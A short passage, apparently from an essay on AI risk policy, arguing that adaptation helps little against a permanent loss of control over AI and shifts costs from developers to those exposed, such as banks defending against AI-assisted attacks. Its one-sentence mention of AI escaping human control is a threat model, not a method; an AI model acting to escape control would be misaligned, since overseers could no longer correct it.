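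Adaptation is much less useful against a permanent loss of control, because nobody could apply the remedy afterwards. It also shifts costs from those who create a risk to those exposed to it, as when a bank pays to strengthen its systems against AI-assisted attacks. Developers therefore have good reason to recommend adaptation and less reason to pay for it.
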